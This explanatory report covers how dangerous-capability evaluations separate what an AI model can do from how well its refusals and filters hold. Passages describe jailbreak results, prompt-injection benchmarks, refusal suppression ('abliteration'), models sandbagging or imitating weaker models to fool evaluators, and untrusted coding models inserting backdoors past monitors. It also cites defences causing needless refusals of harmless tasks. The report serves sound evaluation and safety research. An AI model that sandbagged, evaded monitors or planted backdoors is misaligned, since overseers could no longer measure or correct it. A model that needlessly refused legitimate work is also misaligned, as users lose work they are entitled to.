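# Measuring what an AI system can do and testing whether its safeguards hold

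## What an AI system can do and what its safeguards let it do

Capability elicitation means getting an AI system to perform as well as it can on a test. It matters most for tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone grow a pathogen, because developers and governments treat low scores on those tests as a reason to release a model. In safeguard testing, the tester tries to get the system to do dangerous work despite the refusals and filters it will have when the public uses it. Both kinds of testing can use the same tasks, and both produce a percentage of tasks completed, so readers can easily mistake one score for a measure of both capability and safeguards.

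Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for dangerous tasks, and each completes 18. The first can do 90% of the tasks but refuses 80 of the requests, so it succeeds at 18 of the 20 it attempts. The second refuses only 10 requests, but it can do just 20% of the tasks and fails at 72 of the 90 it attempts.

If someone finds a reliable way around the refusals, the skilled model goes from 18% to 90%, while the unskilled one goes from 18% to only 20%. The developer of the skilled model therefore depends entirely on its safeguards. With the unskilled model, a broken safeguard poses little risk until there is a more capable version.

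### Splitting the score

A run could in principle succeed in two ways: the model attempts the task and completes it, or the model declines the task and completes it anyway. If declining means doing nothing, only the former ever happens, and the rules of conditional probability give

observed success = compliance rate × success given compliance

The compliance rate is the share of requests that the system attempts instead of refusing or blocking. In the example, 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.2 both equal 0.18. A model that attempts every request and succeeds 18% of the time would also score 0.18, as would one that attempts 18% of requests and always succeeds. Because many pairs of rates have the same product, readers can't tell from the score alone which pair produced it.

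Real models come in such pairs. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, gave models explicitly malicious tasks that take several steps with simulated tools, such as web search and email. They scored how much of each task a model completed and recorded refusals separately. With no attack on the safeguards, four of the models they tested came out like this:

| Model | Score | Refused | Score on runs not refused |
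|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% |

The models are old, but the arithmetic still applies. Judging by the first column alone, a reader would consider Llama-3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet equally dangerous, even though Claude did twice as well as Llama when it did not refuse.

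The identity holds only roughly in this table. For GPT-4o mini, 78.0% × 77.5% comes to 60.5%, two points below the actual score, probably because an agent that carries out a few steps before refusing still earns partial credit. The last column can also mislead, because it covers only the tasks a model agreed to do, and a model may refuse some tasks more than others. But the models almost never refused harmless versions of the same tasks, and on those Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0% and Llama-3.1 70B scored 44.3%, so the difference in skill is real.

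A test made up only of harmful requests cannot show whether a model is safe or merely incompetent. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, put unethical workplace requests to 30 models in five languages and added 3,300 trials of matched legitimate tasks. The models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks, which is good evidence that most of them could use the tools. Including harmless tasks is just as useful for measuring how much a defence interferes with legitimate work. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that several defences lowered agents' scores on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Scores fell much less on the runs the agents did not refuse, so most of the loss came from needless refusals.

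In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiply a model's compliance rate on openly harmful questions by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, and call the product "effective dangerous capabilities". The two rates come from different questions, so the product is a proxy for the success rate in the identity. They chose this measure because they knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and because publishing one would be a risk.

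In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score twelve commercial models separately on what they know about hazardous chemistry and biology, how well they resist repeated pressure, and how usable their output is once they comply, rather than multiplying the scores together. They argue that measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, since a model may know something and refuse to tell, while measuring refusal alone understates it, since a model may refuse most requests and answer the rest in full. In their tests, the models that resisted best did not produce less usable content when they did comply. Their automated judge scored harm about 18 points higher than human experts did, so the scores can be used to rank models but not to measure absolute risk.

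### Capability, refusal and safeguards

Capability is the best performance a model reaches on a task under a stated range of prompts, tools, training and computing budget. The definition includes the range because performance depends on it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise as things that change a result. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps.

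Capability elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a system's best performance. The methods in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The Institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation obtained and the score better elicitation would have obtained.

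A model refuses when it declines all or part of a task for safety or policy reasons. A model that tries and fails has not refused. A safeguard is anything meant to stop misuse, and Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training it to refuse, surrounding it with filters and monitors, and controlling who may use it. Removing knowledge lowers the success rate on tasks the model complies with, while the other three lower the compliance rate, and it can be hard to tell from outside which of the three did so. Jin and colleagues found that silent drops by a provider's filtering reached a rate of 78.6%, which a careless count would attribute to the model.

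To measure success given compliance directly, an evaluator wants a compliance rate close to 100%. A helpful-only model comes close because its developer trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that such a version may not already exist. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case someone has to build the helpful-only model separately.

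### Following instructions

A model can be able to do a task, and not refuse it, yet score almost nothing because its answers are in the wrong form. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, none of which was meant to test formatting. On one, the same answers from Primus-Merged, a small specialist model, scored 0.3% when the scoring program required an exact match and 80.0% when it accepted a match at the start of the text. In another case, the evaluator caused the low score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark that limited output to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model's host required a higher limit, so every request failed. With the limit set to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

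Output handling also affects a model's score outside cybersecurity. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) ran an open contest on problems from that summer's International Linguistics Olympiad, with a tight limit on computing. The best entry scored 19.8, compared with 9.4 for the organisers' baseline, which used the same model. The organisers attribute the gain to output handling and to decoding, the rule for picking each next word.

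Following instructions is therefore part of elicitation. Under the guidelines of ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, a model should reliably follow instructions and use the format its tools require. The guidelines class both ethical refusals and simple formatting errors as "spurious" failures, meaning failed runs whose cause is easy to fix and doesn't indicate what the model can do.

The phrase "instruction-following robustness" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In safeguard testing, it means resistance to a user's harmful requests. A clearer name for this is "safeguard robustness", meaning how well safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. In work on prompt injection, the user is honest, and the phrase means resistance to instructions that an outsider has planted in material the model reads, such as a web page.

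That usage goes back to Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They asked eight models to answer questions from search results, and planted a second, harmless question at the end of each result. They measured the share of accuracy each model lost on the user's question. They also divided its accuracy on the user's question by the sum of its accuracies on both questions, so that a value near 1 means it answered the user's question and not the planted one. Skill at following instructions did not protect a model, since Zephyr-7B was the easiest to divert even though it did better than many larger models on a general instruction-following test.

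A system can be good at resisting one of these threats and poor at resisting the other. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the same 18 models on a prompt-injection benchmark and on AgentHarm, with higher scores meaning safer on both. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.94 for resisting injections and 0.42 on harmful tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 and 0.89. The contrast is probably less clear than it looks, because the AgentHarm score is one minus the share of the harmful task completed. A model can therefore score well by failing at the task as well as by refusing it, which is the same problem as with the 18% figure.

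### Two maxima

Somebody who wants to misuse a model will try several approaches and keep the one that works, so the quantities that matter are maxima and not averages:

capability = the highest score over elicitation methods, with safeguards off

safeguard failure = the highest score over attacks, with safeguards on

ARC Evals applies the same rule to capability: an evaluator with several versions of a model or its scaffold should use whichever performs best. To test safeguards in AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried two simple jailbreaks, inputs meant to get a safeguarded model to do what it should refuse, on Claude 3 Haiku. The model scored 11.1% on direct requests, 6.6% with one jailbreak and 33.9% with the other. The figure to report is 33.9%, not an average, because the failed attack doesn't reduce what the successful one achieved.

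Yet 33.9% is only the best result from two attacks. Nobody can try every prompt, tool, scaffold or attack, and the highest score among the methods somebody did try cannot exceed the highest score among all the methods there are. Each search gives a lower bound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record in AgentHarm shows the bound moving: 13.5% for direct requests, 26.9% with the weaker of the two attacks, 68.7% with the stronger, and 79.7% when the evaluators took the best of five tries on each task. An evaluator could have stopped at any of these points and published the number. (Lucky runs and memorised answers can push a score above true ability, so the bound assumes that evaluators have dealt with those.)

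Tests with the safeguards off can also underestimate what a model can do because, as ARC Evals notes, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might add. Bowen and colleagues write that tests with safeguards on give only a lower bound on harm, since jailbreaks keep evolving, and that tests with safeguards off are not guaranteed to draw out everything a model can do.

Both shortfalls make a model look safer than it is. Testers can also confuse the effects of safeguards with limits on capability. If they get past the refusals but give the model a clumsy scaffold, it will do the dangerous task badly, and the low score will look like a success for the safeguards. If they leave refusals on during a capability test, the refusals will look like lack of skill. If a jailbroken model outscores the same model with its safeguards off, the capability test was probably too weak,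 because removing safeguards should not make a model less able.

A low score on a capability test is reassuring only to the extent that the testers searched thoroughly for the capability. A 5% score after months of work with tools and extra training is more reassuring than the same score after an afternoon of prompting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that providers publish capability results as lower bounds and state the elicitation conditions.

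Statistics can put an upper bound on how often a system produces harmful output. If *n* independent test prompts produce none, then with 95% confidence the true rate *p* is below the value that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the bound is about one in 174. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure as the strongest claim a laboratory can make from AdvBench about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases, and says the laboratory should report that figure instead of saying it saw no harmful outputs. The bound applies only to the average rate over prompts like those in the test. An attacker does not choose prompts at random, and one wording could work every time even if the average rate is tiny.

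*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement of research goals, concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. More effort would help, but Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that effort alone cannot solve the problem. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, an evaluator who sees only its behaviour cannot tell the two apart, however thorough the tests. An evaluator who concludes from such tests that a model lacks a skill is therefore assuming that the model was trying.

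## Deciding what the evaluation has to show

A developer usually defends releasing a powerful model in one of two ways. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm in question, even if someone gets past every safeguard. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause the harm, but claims that refusals, filters, monitoring or account checks will stop people from using that ability. The evaluator has to know which claim the result will support, because each requires a different version of the model and a different kind of test.

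The term "inability argument" comes from Clymer and co-authors' 2024 work on safety cases for AI. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, already common in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

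### Two arguments for a release

To support an inability argument, evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it good tools and plenty of computing power, and see how well it does the dangerous task. To support a safeguards argument, they attack the system as the public will get it, with every filter and account check running, and see how much dangerous help they can extract. An ordinary test of the public version supports neither argument, because refusals can look like a lack of skill and nobody has tried to get around them.

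Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, either argument could justify releasing a model. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is similar. If a model reaches none of the capability levels Google has defined, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If the model does reach one, Google has to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough for release.

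One convincing demonstration that the model can do the task defeats an inability argument, but a safeguards argument may still hold after a successful jailbreak, depending on what the developer claimed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three possible claims about misuse: that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and that the people with access will not misuse the model. A jailbreak refutes only the claim about refusals. Evaluators need to test the monitoring claim by finding out how long an attacker can work before someone notices, and they might test the access claim by trying to get an account they should not have.

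OpenAI had to move from one argument to the other in the summer of 2026 for its model Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra had those capabilities, but the inability argument had already failed because the developer must show that the model falls short. By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for release in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore depends on stronger safeguards.

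Developers sometimes also argue that a release changes little because similar models are already available. Google counts this in favour of a release when it judges the remaining risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards on this ground only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its own protection stronger than the other developer's. The evidence for this argument has to come from other companies' models, not from tests of the developer's own.

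### Standing in for the adversary

An inability argument always concerns particular users, since a model that is no use to a novice may still be dangerous when used by a trained team. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, testers try to do at least as well as any person who might prompt, equip or retrain the model to do harm. In generalization-bounding elicitation, they try to find out how dangerous the model itself might become if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. The techniques are much the same, and many evaluations need both kinds of elicitation.

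Clymer describes elicitation as a way to get an upper bound on performance, whereas a search over methods gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The two statements are about different quantities. Let *E* be the best score the evaluators reach, *A* the best score the adversary will reach, and *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The evaluators want to show that *A* is below *T*, and they can do so if

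*A* ≤ *E* < *T*

The test can establish that *E* is below *T*, but not that *A* is no higher than *E*, so the evaluators need a separate reason to think the adversary will do no better than they did. If they suspect the adversary might do slightly better, they can add a safety margin *m* and require *E* + *m* < *T*.

Clymer justifies human-bounding elicitation by comparing the skill and labour of the red team (the testers who play the attacker) with those of the people it stands in for. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. The team is weaker than the worldwide community of people who tinker with open models, but when that community publishes a better method, the team can read about it as easily as the terrorists can, so it keeps its advantage over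 them.

The comparison should include time as well as headcount. Suppose the red team's 100 contractors have two weeks before a release, or 200 person-weeks. Ten equally skilled attackers who spend a year on the same model put in 520 person-weeks, more than twice as much work.

Anthropic plans to make a measured comparison of this sort for safeguards. One aim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. Outperforming the participants would be better evidence than a headcount, although people who report jailbreaks for a reward may differ from people who want to use them.

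Clymer applies the test only to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. In practice, scaffolds and training methods keep improving, and no developer can hire a red team as capable as the whole field of machine learning. The developer can forecast the improvements and allow a safety margin for them, or repeat the evaluation as new methods appear. Repeating it helps only while the model is secure on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

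In generalization-bounding elicitation, the adversary is the model, so comparing people is not enough. Clymer describes an untrusted model that writes code for a company and might insert backdoors, or hidden ways into the software. Researchers built programming problems in which models tried to insert backdoors despite monitoring, and a red team prompted the models to carry out the most promising attacks. This replaced a model whose intentions nobody knew with one that was trying to do damage. The researchers then used statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors might get through over a whole deployment.

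This works only if the substitute performs at least as well as the real model would. A model trained only to be helpful may still be averse to harmful tasks. It may also imitate people when another approach would work better. For example, if asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it might write what a person would write instead of working out how to fool the detector. It might also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose. To rule this out, evaluators need further assumptions about what training would have removed.

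The problem also affects tests of human misuse. If the model holds back with the red team but would not with a real attacker, *E* is too low, however skilled the red team is.

### Three adversaries

Most of the test's design follows from who the adversary is. For three common cases, reasonable assumptions would be:

| | Novice with a public chatbot | Well-funded group with downloaded weights | Staff with an internal model |
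|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The product anyone can sign up for | The model itself, to run and retrain at will | Internal tools, perhaps including versions that do not refuse |
| Skill | An undergraduate science degree, plus jailbreaks that other people have published | Recent PhDs and machine-learning engineers | The people who built the model |
| Budget | A subscription and spare time | Millions of dollars and as long as it takes | The company's own computing, within its access rules |
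| Safeguards to assume | All of them, under attack by experts | None | Access controls, logging and monitoring, with few refusals |
| Arguments available | Inability or safeguards | Inability | Mostly safeguards |

OpenAI's lower danger threshold for biology and chemistry, called "High", concerns help given to novices. A model reaches it by giving someone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. An argument that a model is unable to give this help should therefore rest on how much further novices get with a version of the model that does not refuse than without it. Testing whether the model can answer experts' questions costs less to run, but novices may not know what to ask or may be unable to carry out what they are told.

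Novices would make a poor red team for testing safeguards, though, because one expert can publish a jailbreak for thousands of novices to copy. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it said the main biological threat it considered involved many users getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model. Evaluators should therefore assume a novice's skill in the laboratory and an expert's skill at getting past the filters.

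A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them has the model. Google warns that releasing them may allow people to remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer rely on refusals, filters or accounts to argue that the model is safe. It has to show that the model could not do the harm even after a determined, well-funded group had retrained it. OpenAI therefore calls for capability tests of models whose weights it will release to include fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

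Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from the world's top universities. A red team standing in for such a group needs its own specialists in both the dangerous subject and machine learning, and enough computing power to try several rounds of fine-tuning. Even then, it can match only what the group could do today. The group can wait for better methods, and the developer cannot take the weights back, so the safety margin should be larger than for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

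If the developer keeps the weights private, it can argue that the group will never get them. Google makes part of this argument for biological and chemical weapons. The people likely to gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources, and Google considers them unlikely to pose much of a threat to well-protected weights. This is a safeguards argument, and the evidence for it comes from tests of the company's security.

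A red team usually consists of some of a company's own employees, so it will struggle to outdo the staff as a whole. Google accepts this where the danger is that a model might greatly speed up AI research. It generally assumes that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than it does, but it does not expect anyone to put significantly more into AI research. To judge whether a model has reached that danger level, Google may therefore consider both test results and how much the model has actually sped up Google's own work.

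Companies differ on how much to worry about employees misusing a model. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for the misuse risks it tracks. Anthropic recommends that, once a model can automate the work of large research teams, developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help from it in causing a catastrophe. It thinks internal controls should also restrain the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. The two positions concern different capabilities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

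Testing the public version's refusals reveals little about what insiders could do, because their tools may lack those refusals. A better test is to have someone attempt a forbidden task with the internal tools and see whether the access rules stop it or the monitors detect it. Internal use also calls for generalization-bounding elicitation, because a model with wide access to a company's systems could do damage even if no employee is malicious. If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which the model pursues harmful aims of its own, before large-scale internal use.

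### What the rules ask of elicitation

The European Union's standard is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the chapter as committing signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the evaluation. Their methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model. Examples of these methods include fine-tuning the model and changing its prompts, tools, scaffold or the amount of computing it may use per answer. In Clymer's terms, the requirement to match misusers is human-bounding, while the one on deception relates to generalization-bounding.

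The Code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can demand information, get access to models or order recalls. Few companies face the obligations in the Code's safety chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the chapter wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 would.

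OpenAI has the most specific standard of the three companies. Its evaluations should approximate all the capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Evaluators use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that refuses almost none of the test questions. If they suspect sandbagging, they should either find a method that overcomes it or work from a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve.

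That text dates from April 2025. In a May 2026 document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold.

Google is less specific. Its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (inference compute is the computing a model uses while answering). Google defines its danger levels by the risk a model would pose without safeguards. That implies testing without refusals, but Google's passage on elicitation, unlike OpenAI's, sets no limit on them. To allow for what its tests miss, Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches a danger level.

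Anthropic's requirements have become looser with each major revision of its policy. The early policy had numerical rules, such as spending 1% of computing on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general duty to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how future research might raise the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison from before the latest revisions, lists Anthropic among seven companies whose policies covered elicitation. The Anthropic policy in force since July 2026 has no standard for elicitation. The company commits instead to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publishing what it finds. Readers of its reports will have to judge whether the red team was as capable as the adversary,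 which they can do only if Anthropic describes what the team did.

All three companies keep capability findings separate from safeguard findings, at least on paper. OpenAI compiles a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, considers both before recommending a release. Google first assesses "inherent" risk, meaning the harm the model could contribute to without safeguards, and then the "residual" risk that remains with them. Anthropic publishes a single Risk Report every three to six months, with separate items for evidence about capabilities and discussion of safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk for each threat.

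At OpenAI and Google, the capability finding also comes first and can end the process. If a model scores below OpenAI's warning levels, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its danger levels. A capability test with weak elicitation can therefore do more damage than a weak test of safeguards, because a model that wrongly passes it may be released before anyone has tested its safeguards against the threat that the test covers.

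## Obtaining a version of the model that does not refuse

An evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill has to test a version that attempts almost every task. Developers can train such a version. Other evaluators have to rely on what the developer will share or use a substitute, and most substitutes can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Why there may be no earlier model to go back to

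Developers often do not finish a capable model before adding refusals, so evaluators may not be able to get a version that does not refuse by asking for an earlier copy. The term "pre-mitigation model" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the developer adds safeguards to a finished model. That is roughly true of filters and account checks, which run outside the model and which the developer can switch off.

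A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it has no training to refuse, but it would do badly on many tests because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions either. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant and, as Bowen and colleagues noted, may teach it helpfulness and refusal together. If so, a copy saved halfway through has learned some of each, and no copy is both fully helpful and free of refusals.

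A helpful-only model built separately may differ from the released model in more than its refusals. Bowen and colleagues' standard is that it should do about as well as the released model, or better, on uncontroversial subjects where neither refuses. An evaluator who skips this comparison might test a weaker model than the one the public will get.

### The options compared

| Version | Who can get it | What it leaves in place | How it can mislead |
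|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | The developer, and outsiders it chooses | Occasional refusals | It may be an earlier or less polished model than the released one |
| Released model with its filters off | The developer, and outsiders it chooses | The model's own refusal training | Refusals can pass for failures |
| Trusted-access version | Customers the developer has vetted | Refusal training and some filters | Readers may think it has no safeguards |
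| Third-party release with refusals suppressed | Anyone, if the original weights are public | Whatever refusals the modification missed | The modification may have changed the model's skills |
| Harmless proxy questions for the released model | Anyone who can use the model | Every safeguard | Skill at the proxy may not carry over to the dangerous task |

Even a helpful-only model may not show everything it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes biology tests in which refusals tended to lower the scores, so the company took several results from an earlier, helpful-only copy. That copy still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions. Experts who worked with the model also found that it made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as figures.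 Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only copy. If so, the experts rated a less useful assistant than an attacker would have after bypassing the finished model's safeguards.

Switching off the filters is easier, since the developer doesn't have to train anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports cybersecurity tests run this way. In one, the model tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it fully succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the test, but the model made at least partial progress in 218 attempts, so at most 32 could have been outright refusals.

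Trusted-access versions have fewer filters and go to customers the developer has vetted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and their successors. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI has a similar plan for Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version blocks users from creating exploits, while trusted users will eventually get access to more complex work.

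A trusted-access version of a model may still have safeguards, though it is easy to mistake for one without them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one passage of its card, but elsewhere calls Mythos's safeguards "more permissive" than Fable's and reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. An evaluator with trusted access therefore has to count refusals as carefully as someone testing the public product.

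An evaluator can avoid refusals by asking harmless proxy questions. Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics gave models RNA sequences with measured scores, then asked them to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 skilled people, so the models could be compared with humans. Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator. A model that fails it probably can't design novel biological sequences, but one that passes may still lack other skills needed to make a weapon.

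Short proxies can also miss a large difference between models. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 for a protein-design project that called for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early copy of Opus 5 had two tries and produced 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but the short tests had not shown Mythos 5 ahead at all.

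### Checks before use

An evaluator can't tell from a label such as "helpful-only" how often a model refuses. In their 2025 survey of company reports, Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without making clear how often it refused, and that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused. Before trusting a version's scores, an evaluator should measure how often it refuses harmful requests, confirm that it does as well as the original on harmless tasks, and read enough of its output to check that it is coherent.

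When Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in open coding models for *Willing but Unable*, they accepted a modified model only if it refused at most 5% of a separate set of harmful prompts, still wrote valid, plausible code, and had a perplexity on harmless prompts within 0.5 of the original's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise suggests damage. Without these checks, they note, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the modification had broken the model.

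A small leftover refusal rate does limited harm, and an evaluator can put a bound on it. Suppose the model succeeds in a share *S* of its attempts and refuses in a share *r*. If it would have succeeded every time it refused, its score would have been *S* + *r*, so

*S* ≤ score without refusals ≤ *S* + *r*

A model that scores 18% and refuses 5% of the time could have scored at most 23% under the same conditions without refusing. If it scores 18% and refuses 80% of the time, the upper limit is 98%, so the test rules out almost nothing. To be 95% confident that the refusal rate on such prompts is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 independent prompts without a refusal, by the formula given earlier for harmful outputs.

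Those prompts should come from the test itself, because refusal rates vary a great deal with details that seem irrelevant. One of Carleo and colleagues' unmodified models refused 73% of requests to put a flaw into long web applications, but only 5% of requests to put the same flaw into short pieces of code. Someone who checked the model only on the short pieces would have thought refusals hardly mattered.

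Perplexity is a rather crude check on skill, since a model can predict ordinary text as well as before and still be worse at a specific task. A better check is to run the original and modified models on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. For a cybersecurity test, these tasks might involve finding and repairing flaws in practice software.

### When willingness and ability come apart

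Carleo and colleagues wanted examples of insecure code to train programs that detect security flaws. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to rewrite 70 safe Python programs so that each contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database. They repeated every request three times, before and after suppressing refusals. Three automatic tools screened the results, and two of the researchers judged whatever the tools flagged.

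The model sizes are in billions of parameters, another name for weights. In each cell, the first figure is for the long web applications and the second is for the short pieces of code.

| Model | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7B | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14B | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

Before the change, the largest model looked the least capable, because it refused everything. Afterwards it succeeded in 88 to 97% of attempts. The smallest model had rarely refused, and suppressing its few refusals didn't help. It still succeeded in only 25 to 48% of attempts, and it often failed because it copied the safe code and added a comment, or edited the wrong part of the program.

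The 7B model's results on the long applications also allow a test of whether suppressing refusals changed anything besides compliance. Before the change, the model refused 44 of 60 attempts and succeeded in 13 of the other 16, or 81%. If only compliance changed, and the programs it had refused were no harder than the rest, its new success rate should have been near 81%. It was 90%, but the difference could easily be chance because the first figure is based on only 16 attempts.

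The study covers one family of small, fairly old models and one kind of flaw, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also had no tests of whether the rewritten programs still worked. But they counted both refusals and successes on the same tasks, before and after, which showed that refusals had been hiding the 14B model's ability and that the 3B model was less capable.

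### Releases that other people have modified

Most evaluators would rather download a modified model than make one. Publishers often call these releases "abliterated", meaning that they claim to have changed the weights to suppress refusals. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) tested whether two such releases, one based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and the other on Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, do better than the original models on cybersecurity tasks.

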